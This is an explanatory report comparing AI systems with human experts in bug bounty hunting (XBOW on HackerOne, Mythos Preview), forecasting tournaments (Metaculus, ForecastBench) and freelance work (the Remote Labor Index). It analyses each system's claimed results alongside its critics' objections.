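HackerOne has hundreds of thousands of potential targets, too many for a startup to test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company narrowed them down. XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's written rules into a list of permitted targets. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. Other software scored the sites by how promising they looked and grouped near-identical copies so that the system didn't test the same thing repeatedly. The engineers who designed the scoring deserve some of the credit,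 since choosing where to look is part of a hunter's skill.

Language models also tend to report flaws that don't exist. XBOW dealt with this by using *validators*, automated checks that try to confirm each finding before anyone reports it. Some validators use a language model, while others are ordinary programs, such as one that opens the site in a browser and checks whether the supposed effect occurs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on the system, favours the second kind. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he advises people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability."

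XBOW's security staff then reviewed every finding before submission, because HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots*, from February 2025, requires human experts to investigate and confirm whatever a hackbot finds. XBOW describes the findings as fully automated, which may well be accurate for the search itself, but HackerOne received only the reports that XBOW's staff had approved. The company's account doesn't include how many they held back. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor put the system's false-positive rate (the share of its findings that turn out to be wrong) at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

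The June announcement covered only the US ranking, where XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's, according to TechSpot. HackerOne's rankings start afresh every three months (Juang, Bekkema and Wong, *"I am the greatest!" New HackerOne Quarterly Leaderboards*). XBOW says it had no backlog of older reports awaiting triage that could have earned it points in the new quarter. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also reached first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. The company then stopped pursuing rank and turned to testing customers' software before release.

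### What the organisations decided

XBOW published the status of its reports with the June announcement. The status categories add up to 1,044 reports, slightly fewer than the "nearly 1,060" XBOW gives as the total.

| Status in June 2025 | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
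| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Organisations had accepted (resolved or triaged) 433 reports, about 41% of the total. Another 158 were still new or pending, and it would be unfair to count those as failures. Without them, organisations had accepted 49% of the 886 decided reports. If duplicates also count as real finds, the figure rises to 72%.

An organisation that pays for reports will care most about the 49%, because it learns nothing new from a duplicate. The 72% is more relevant to the system's ability, since finding a flaw is just as hard when someone else has already reported it. That figure could be too high, because HackerOne's scoring rules allow for duplicates of rejected reports, so some of the 208 duplicates may not describe real flaws. It could also be too low, because an informative report can describe a real flaw that the programme has chosen to exclude,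 such as one in another company's software. XBOW says that many of its 209 informative reports were of this kind. If all 209 described real flaws, the share would be 96%, although a hunter who had followed the programmes' rules more closely would not have filed some of them.

XBOW's own counts contradict its claim in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue. Organisations had not yet decided on 158 reports, and another 245 were closed as informative (209) or not applicable (36, most of which XBOW's staff withdrew themselves). The post also mentions "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, which doesn't fit a total of about 1,060 reports. De Moor told CyberScoop that every reported bug had been validated. That could be true if he meant XBOW's own checks, and XBOW may have confused those checks with the customers' decisions in the post.

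Even with these caveats, the main result is that the owners of live systems accepted 433 reports as real flaws they hadn't already known about. We can't calculate a success rate per target from these counts, because XBOW doesn't say how many sites its system searched without finding anything.

### Were the finds routine?

Several security professionals told CyberScoop that XBOW had mostly found the easier kinds of flaw. Prins said tools like it excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He said they struggle with loopholes in a company's workflow, because recognising one requires knowing what the company intended. Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the US government, called the finds "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, said the flaws such systems find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and to confirm with a program. If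 he is right, the validators that made XBOW accurate also limited what it could find, since it would do best on flaws they can check.

Prins also gave XBOW a score of about 17 out of 50, apparently for Impact. A bounty in the band just below a programme's average adds 15 points and one just above it adds 25, so a score of 17 means that more than half of XBOW's bounties earned no more than 15 points. In most programmes a few large payments probably pull the average up, so the typical bounty for anyone else is below it too.

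De Moor disputes that the finds were simple, and XBOW's main evidence is the severity ratings from programme owners. Over 90 days, they rated 54 of its submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third of the 885 were rated high or critical. But organisations had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports in total, so at least about half of the ratings must be for reports they had closed without action, marked as duplicates or not yet decided on. The ratings also cover work for unpaid programmes, which Impact excludes. This may be why the two measures give such different impressions.

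XBOW's best-known find was a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks security product that employees use to connect to their company's network. XBOW counted more than 2,000 affected hosts. In its advisory, *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, Palo Alto Networks thanks XBOW for the discovery but rates the flaw low (2.0 out of 10), or medium (5.5) for customers who use one optional feature. The main danger was that attackers could create more convincing phishing links. So the system found a new flaw in a widely used security product, but this is little evidence of whether it could find the most serious kinds.

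The critics' point about volume also holds up when applied to the ranking. XBOW says that most of the 303 triaged reports came from vulnerability disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw without going on to fix it. At 7 points each, the 303 would be worth up to 2,121 points, and the 130 resolved reports would be worth 910. XBOW hasn't published its bounty points. If each resolved report also brought in a bounty worth 17 points, that would add about 2,200, and the triaged reports would make up some 40% of the total. A lead of 25% over the runner-up amounts to a fifth of XBOW's own points, so unpaid programmes could account for all of it. (The runner-up may have earned points from them as well.)

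On this evidence, the critics seem mostly right about the XBOW of 2025. It found many flaws of moderate importance, which a ranking by points favoured. The work still mattered, because criminals exploit ordinary flaws too, and these had remained in systems whose owners had invited the public to look for them. The business case was less clear, since De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties had not yet covered the cost of running the system.

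### Rankings and entrants since 2025

HackerOne changed its rankings within weeks of XBOW taking first place. It announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI* that it would separate individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". Prins's reason was that XBOW is a company with several people and venture capital behind it, while most of its competitors worked alone. Individuals who use AI can still be ranked as individuals.

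Another ranking, HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard*, gives less weight to volume. It multiplies a hunter's reputation by their percentiles for Signal and Impact. A hunter with 5,000 reputation points, at the 90th percentile for Signal and the 30th for Impact, would score 1,350. A hunter with 2,500 points, at the 90th percentile for both, would score 2,025 and rank higher.

By May 2026, HackerOne had also introduced stricter conduct rules for organisations that run automation on the platform, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). These organisations must identify reports that an AI agent generated. Misuse of AI, such as submitting many poor reports to claim priority, leads to a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban.

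AI bug hunting no longer requires a company. *We built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) describes a system that two experienced hunters, one of them a full-time cardiologist, built on commercial AI coding agents. The system found 126 flaws in the first half of 2026, which the two reported to HackerOne programmes, to Google and directly to other companies. Recipients had accepted or were still reviewing 77, had closed 35 as duplicates and had rejected 14. The hunters count all but those 14 as confirmed, which gives 89%. On the same generous definition, which includes undecided reports, XBOW's figure would be 77%.

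The two hunters' raw results were much worse. About 80% of the system's early findings were false, and a second agent that tried to disprove each one reduced this only to about 60%. So few of the 126 reports were rejected that either the hunters filtered out most of the false alarms before reporting anything or the system improved a great deal later on.

The finds also appear more serious than XBOW's. Thacker and JD list 88 of the 126 (70%) as high or critical, and their largest bounty was $15,000. Many of the flaws let one user see or change what belonged to another. To recognise such a flaw, the system has to work out what each user should be able to do, which is a step towards the problems of intent that Prins considered hard for AI. However, the model was far from working alone, because the two hunters chose the targets and wrote detailed instructions from their own experience.

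Other AI-assisted bug hunters have reported similar results. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help it compromise OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. Hacktron AI also credits its agents with finding a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, far higher than the score for the flaw XBOW found in GlobalProtect. A researcher called Brutecat says an AI-assisted system helped him earn more than $500,000 from Google in under three months, but Google had not confirmed the sum when TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) appeared.

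HackerOne still sees a gap between human hackers and AI, though a smaller one than the 2025 criticism might suggest. Its CEO, Kara Sprague, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but less reliable when the weakness depends on how a business operates, such as an abusable refund process. She declines to predict how long people will keep this advantage. HackerOne sells access to human researchers, so it has an interest in their remaining necessary, just as XBOW has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

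### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A successful attack requires finding a weakness and then developing an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. AI systems can improve at one faster than the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

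Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation ability. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were nearly saturated.

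Progress has continued since that review. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the AI has to find its way through a series of weaknesses. This tests more than a single exploit does, but the designers still put the weaknesses there deliberately.

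The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The best models had already saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it had to rely on what happened in practice. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new types of flaw.

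But the same programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If organisations had spent that much on searching with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. XBOW's total of 1,060 reports may also reflect how many sites it searched, since a system that searches more sites will find more flaws even if it is no better at searching.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a test whose results depend less on spending. Other AI tools had already searched curl's heavily audited code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. One project is a small sample, and there may have been little left to find.

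Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that Mythos Preview probably improves on them here by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. These gains come partly from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that can build one does part of the checking that XBOW left to validators and staff.

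## How close are AI forecasters to the best human forecasters?

In about a year, the best AI forecasters went from clearly worse than a team of top human forecasters to roughly as good. On Metaculus, a team of ten Pro forecasters beat a team of ten AI systems by a wide margin in the second quarter of 2025. In the spring and summer tournaments of 2026, the Pros still scored higher, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The questions in these tournaments are short-term and have clear answers. How individual people and bots compare also depends on the rules, especially how a tournament treats skipped questions and what its entrants can see.

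### How a forecast becomes a score

One question in the spring 2026 tournament asked whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Metaculus publishes each question with background and *resolution criteria*, which define exactly what counts as a yes. For this question, the criteria might need to specify whether a confidential draft counts. Forecasters submit a probability and can usually change it until the question closes. Once the answer is known, Metaculus resolves the question as Yes or No. If a question turns out to have no clear answer, Metaculus can annul it, and nobody gets a score. It annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions.

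Some questions ask for a number or a choice among several options. One asked for the average US price of gasoline in April 2026, which was $4.103 a gallon. Forecasters had to spread their probability over the range of possible prices, and their score depended on how much they had put near the actual price.

Scoring starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a logarithm is used because forecasters then get their best average score by stating what they really believe. The logarithm also penalizes overconfidence severely. On the scale used below, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains about 1 point if right and loses about 230 if wrong.

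The *peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. If forecaster $i$ gave probability $p_i$ to the actual outcome, and $n$ people answered, then

$$\text{Peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\ln p_j\right)$$

Suppose Anna gives an event an 80% chance, Ben gives it 50% and Carla gives it 60%. If the event happens, Anna's score is $100 \times (\ln 0.8 - (\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.6)/2)$, or about 37.9. If it doesn't happen, the calculation uses the chances they gave of it not happening, which are 20%, 50% and 40%.

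| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| Ben | 50% | −32.6 | +57.0 |
| Carla | 60% | −5.3 | +23.5 |

Anna can lose more than twice as much as she can gain. If the true chance is 80%, as she believes, she will still earn about 14 points on average from questions like this one. She breaks even if the true chance is 68%.

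The scores in each column add up to zero, so a forecaster's peer score also depends on who else is forecasting. If a fourth person had said 5% and the event happened, Anna's same forecast would have scored 117.7 instead of 37.9. Comparing peer scores from different tournaments is therefore risky. Metaculus users' combined forecast averages 14.8 against the site's ordinary users, which is very good there, but a bot that averages 14.8 against other bots may be a better or worse forecaster than the Metaculus users combined.

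An ordinary peer score is an average over the whole time a question is open, with zero for the time before the competitor's first forecast. A *spot* peer score counts only the forecast in place at one moment, which in the bot tournaments is when the question closes. A *head-to-head* score is a spot peer score with only two competitors. If the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability of $b$ and the Pro team gave it $h$, the bot team's score is $100 \ln(b/h)$. For example, if $b$ is 60% and $h$ is 80%, the score is −28.8.

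### The spring 2026 tournament

Metaculus ran the tournament from 7 January to 15 April 2026, and *FutureEval Spring Results* is its main analysis. The tournament had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers competing for $50,000. Ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of those questions, which Metaculus picked largely at random from each week's list.

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allowed no human in the loop and required developers to let Metaculus inspect their code. Developers could improve their bots during the season but could not approve or correct individual forecasts. The result is therefore easier to credit to AI than XBOW's bug bounty ranking, because XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission.

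The Pros and the bots worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half before the question closed and could not see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros could therefore correct each other's mistakes, while the bots always had access to the latest news.

Metaculus compared the ten Pros with a team of ten bots. It chose the bots with the highest total scores on questions other than the 99 shared ones, because choosing them by their scores on those 99 would have favoured bots that got lucky. A team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their distributions on numeric questions.

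Head to head against the Pros, the bots averaged −1.25 points per question (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). On a yes-or-no question, that average is equivalent to the bots giving 79% to something that happened when the Pros gave it 80%, and the ends of the interval are equivalent to the bots giving it about 76% and 82%. The Pros won narrowly, but the data are also compatible with a small lead for the bots (one-sided p = 0.247). The data do rule out a gap close to the previous year's, when the bot team scored −20.03.

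The Pro team outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the average difference in their scores was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen just because one team makes more extreme forecasts. If the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90%, the Pros score about 5 points more than the bots if the event happens and 69 fewer if it doesn't. The average accounts for the size of each win, so it measures forecasting accuracy better than the share of questions won.

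The bot team trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but led on numeric ones (+3.47). In the second quarter of 2025, it had trailed on all three types, by 14.8, 32.9 and 23.2 points. The samples are small, with nine multiple-choice questions in the spring comparison.

The lead on numeric questions may also come partly from how forecasters enter their answers. Bots can send Metaculus a probability distribution of almost any shape, while people have to draw theirs by clicking on a screen. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. This raised the bots' scores without adding any information about the number of aircraft. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes the advantage, but only when it noticed the problem.

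### Why individual Pros did better than the team result suggests

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and the bots as individuals on the 99 shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and Preseen-Atlas, from the forecasting startup Preseen, came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro.

The ranking uses the sum of each entrant's scores, so a skipped question counts as zero. The Pros each answered nearly every question (96 to 99), but many bots skipped more. Another Preseen bot, Preseen-Chestnut, finished 15th even though it averaged 23.16 points on the 71 questions it answered, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had. That average is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 35), so the bot may well not have been as good as those Pros. But the "nine out of ten" result reflects both how many questions the entrants answered and how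 accurate their forecasts were.

Nearly every Pro beat every bot, yet the two teams finished almost level, probably because combining forecasts helps the bots more. Taking the median cancels out many of the errors that forecasters make independently. The Pros, unlike the bots, could see what the others thought, so each Pro's forecast probably contained some of the group's knowledge before Metaculus combined them. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse than that because they included weaker bots.

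The spring results therefore favour a Pro for someone who wants one forecaster, but the kind of forecaster made little difference when ten were combined.

### Earlier seasons and summer 2026

The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pro team for every season in which the two were compared. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given an actual outcome if the Pros had given it 80%.

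| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 80% |

The bots did not visibly improve over the first four seasons, even though the models behind them did. The intervals are so wide that the true gap might have been about 15 points throughout. The question types also changed. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter of 2025 for Metaculus, note that it was the first season to include numeric and multiple-choice questions as well as yes-or-no ones. The new types can't fully explain the lack of visible improvement, because the bot team still scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions alone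 in the second quarter.

Nobody knows whether the bots caught up with the Pros gradually or all at once, because there was no comparison between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. By spring 2026, developers had better models and had also become better at building harnesses for them. The best of the simple bots that Metaculus runs came 18th that season, whereas a simple bot had come second a year earlier.

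The summer results agree with the spring ones. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pro team beat the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question. The interval in the table, calculated from his two-sided p-value of 0.935, is wider than the spring interval. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result of −1.25, but the change is far too small to count as progress. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

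The ranking of individuals changed more. Only four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Metaculus cautions in its spring analysis that individual rankings are noisier than team averages, but this one suggests that the best individual bots are now competitive with a typical Pro.

### Why bots did well earlier in the Metaculus Cup

In 2025, AI did much better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with a $5,000 prize pool. The startup Mantic's system came 8th out of 549 in the summer cup and 4th out of 539 in the next one. The summer cup overlapped with the tournament that the Pros won by 20 points, so improvements in AI between the two can't explain the difference.

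Mantic's bot has since competed under both sets of rules. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, it ranked fourth among the bots. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together, it came 19th, below all ten Pros. It averaged 12.87 points, compared with 18.58 for the lowest-scoring Pro. It answered all 99 questions, so skipped questions do not explain its lower rank.

Much of the contrast comes from who is competing. The Pro comparison uses ten people whom Metaculus selected for their records, while the cup is open to anyone and most entrants answer only a fraction of the questions. In the cup where Mantic came fourth, one of the simple bots that Metaculus runs came 23rd of 539. It also came 23rd among the 42 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Mantic's real competition was therefore closer to 42 forecasters than to 539, so although fourth place is still an excellent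 result, calling it "the top 1%" would exaggerate it.

Skipped questions can also put a bot above a better human forecaster. The cup ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores, and Metaculus gives 0 for any question they didn't forecast. Suppose a season has 50 questions. A Pro who enters in her spare time and averages 20 points on 25 of them gets 500 points, while a bot that averages 12 points on all 50 gets 600. In the Pro comparison, the same rule works against the bots, because the Pros answer nearly everything while some bots miss questions through technical failures.

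The cup also rewards frequent updating, because its forecasting prize depends on time-averaged scores, according to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*. If important news arrives on the third day of a ten-day question, a bot that checks every few hours gets credit for its new forecast almost immediately. A person who next looks on the eighth day is scored on an outdated forecast for five days. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, questions in the bot tournament close after an hour and a half and only the forecast in place at closing counts, so bots there have little reason to update.

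Cup entrants can also use the crowd's forecast. On its page for the summer 2025 cup, Metaculus advised people to check the community's forecasts and comments. Many tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast at first, because people could do well just by copying it, but it becomes visible later. The crowd's forecast is better than most of the individual forecasts that go into it, so a bot that starts from it and makes a few sensible adjustments could rank high without being very good at forecasting from scratch. It is unknown whether Mantic's system did this. Human entrants had the same opportunity, so this doesn't make the cup unfair, but it narrows the differences between entrants and makes a high place weaker evidence of independent judgement.

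The general rules in Metaculus (2025) bar bots from winning prizes unless a contest's own rules allow it, so in most contests a high ranking brings a bot's developer only publicity. A cup has about fifty questions, so luck greatly affects the ranking of closely matched forecasters.

Together, these differences are enough for a bot to finish above some Pros in the cup and below nearly all of them in the Pro comparison. The Pro comparison is better evidence about forecasting skill, because both sides answer the same questions and Metaculus scores them at the same moment. The cup also measures whether a forecaster will answer every question and keep the answers up to date, which matters in practice and is an obvious advantage for bots.

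More recent cups suggest that bots are doing well through skill as well as persistence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup and Preseen's AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, during the summer cup, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. The current cup runs until 1 January 2027.

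De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI has less need to do so. He still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and make mistakes with probability. He also warns that cup results are a less stringent test than direct comparisons, a caution that is somewhat more credible because he works with Preseen.

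### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well AI systems predict future events. It compares them with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some questions, which FRI calls market questions, come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Others, called dataset questions, are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics.

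According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in July 2026, the leading system came from the startup Cassi AI. That system's accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41), nor was that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi AI's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI considers these closer to human-style forecasting because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data. On a preliminary ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

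FRI last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the AI systems and the people in its comparison have mostly answered different questions. FRI adjusts for this statistically, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence. Both comparisons point to near-parity, and together they are more convincing than either alone.

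Market questions have a further weakness, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse on these questions than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outranked most of them, so matching the superforecasters on these questions may take less judgement than it appears to.

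In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the related objection that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. In one case involving the US central bank, its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment also says language models haven't equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also cites the large leads Metaculus Pros had held over bots, but those leads had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

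Another criticism is that the test is too hard on AI. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. An AI that matches the median would probably beat most individual superforecasters. The objection applies less to Cassi AI's system, which already combines several models.

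Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support "equal" for a team of the best bots on questions that resolve within a few months. They don't support "beat", because the Pro team had the higher average in both 2026 tournaments and the best individual Pros finished first.

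Alexander also points out that other kinds of forecasting remain largely untested. One example is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a Democratic victory in the next US election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People making decisions often need this kind of forecast most, but it is hard to score because nobody will see what the market would have done if the election had gone the other way.

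### Does trading profit measure forecasting skill?

On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 60%. If an AI system turned $35 into $2 million there, it would have had to beat people who were risking their own money. The profit would be evidence of forecasting skill, though not necessarily conclusive evidence.

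In one idealised case, a trader's profit converts exactly into a forecasting score. Suppose she gives an event probability $p$ when the market price implies $q$, and divides all her money between Yes and No contracts in proportion to her own probabilities. Ignoring fees, her money grows by a factor of $p/q$ if the event happens and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The logarithm of that factor, times 100, is her head-to-head score against the market. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000, which is a total of 1,095 points. A trader who beat the market by an average of 3 points per question would need about 365 questions in a row to do that.

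Real traders rarely bet like this, so profit can be a poor guide to accuracy. A forecaster who agrees with an accurate market is accurate too, but makes no money. Another trader can make a lot without better judgement about the future, by reacting to news a few seconds before everyone else or by buying a contract on one site and selling it for more on another. Profit also depends on how much a trader stakes, so two people with identical forecasts can end up with very different amounts.

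If the trader had been picked in advance, luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a gain. If every price were fair, no betting strategy would give someone with $35 more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million. But people mostly hear about traders who succeeded, since those who lost their money have little reason to publicise it. A complete record of an AI system's trades, with the price and the system's own probability at the time of each one, would be far better evidence of forecasting skill than the final balance, because researchers could use it to score the system against the market directly.

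## Can AI agents do the jobs that clients post on freelance marketplaces?

By November 2026, the best AI agent matched or beat a paid professional on about 41% of 240 freelance projects, up from 2.5% a year earlier. (An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or design software.) However, the projects were copies of finished jobs, and no client was waiting for the result. AI agents rarely compete openly for work on freelance marketplaces, so nobody can look up their record there as they can on AtCoder or HackerOne. Marketplace data show that clients now post fewer jobs of some kinds, but clients can have many reasons for that besides AI's ability to do the work.

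### The Devin video and SWE-Lancer

Upwork registers freelancers as people or agencies and checks their identities, so an AI agent can work there only through somebody's account. Freelancers may use AI tools unless the client objects. Fiverr, another marketplace, introduced a service in 2025 that lets sellers train an AI model on their own past work and charge for what it produces. On both sites, the client sees a human seller's profile and reviews. Agents may therefore already be doing whole jobs without anyone but the seller knowing, and the results go on the seller's record.

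Upwork's agent, Uma, helps clients hire. According to The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026), a business can describe a project and draft a job post inside ChatGPT, and Uma then helps define the work and draw up the contract.

An early attempt to show an agent doing an Upwork job ended in a dispute. In March 2024, the startup Cognition launched Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video billed as showing Devin making money from messy Upwork tasks. The job involved an existing program that detects road damage in photographs. A month later, the software developer Carl Brown argued on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs, that the client had wanted instructions for running the program on a rented Amazon server, and that Devin had not delivered them. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown did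 the work in about 36 minutes, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had taken more than six hours.

Cognition had picked the job, and the video showed no client accepting or paying for the result, so it wasn't evidence that Devin could regularly earn money on Upwork. Getting an unfamiliar program to run was still impressive for an AI in early 2024.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, from February 2025, has 1,488 software tasks that Expensify had posted on Upwork for a total of $1 million. In about half of them, the model writes code, and automated tests operate the program as a user would. In the others, the model acts as a manager and chooses the best of several freelancers' proposals. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth about $400,000. These earnings were hypothetical, because Expensify had already paid people for the work. All the tasks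 came from one company's code, so the benchmark didn't measure how well AI does the design, video and office work that makes up much of a freelance marketplace.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, covers much more of that work. To build it, Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and bought examples of their past jobs, for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way and discarded more than half. The final set of 240 also includes 33 projects from elsewhere online, used with their creators' permission.

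Each project consists of the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. These prices come to roughly $20 an hour. The agents' work is therefore compared with the ordinary paid work of experienced freelancers, which is easier to match than the best work in each field.

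The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The researchers left out work that would be hard to grade in a standard way, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of the work on Upwork. Some exclusions probably raise the score, since an agent might struggle with a job that requires talking to the client. Coding is one of the things agents do best, so the score is probably lowered by other exclusions such as back-end development, the programming behind a website or app, which the judges couldn't easily evaluate in a web browser.

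The test has four steps:

1. The agent receives the brief and the input files, along with a list of file formats that the judges can open.
2. It produces its own version without human help. (Upwork has separately tested agents that get feedback from human experts.)
3. Three trained judges compare the result with the professional's. They give it a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's and a client would accept it, and a 3 if it is better.
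4. The majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project against a detailed checklist. They found that design work could meet every item and still fall short of a professional standard, so the judges now assess the work as a whole.

In one project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. The agent gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to deliver a new 3D model of the ring and realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the attempts of three models from 2026. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs, the small claws that hold the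 stone, were crude and rounded. The Center considers the ring unprofessional and says a client would not accept it as finished work, though a casual viewer might well have done so.

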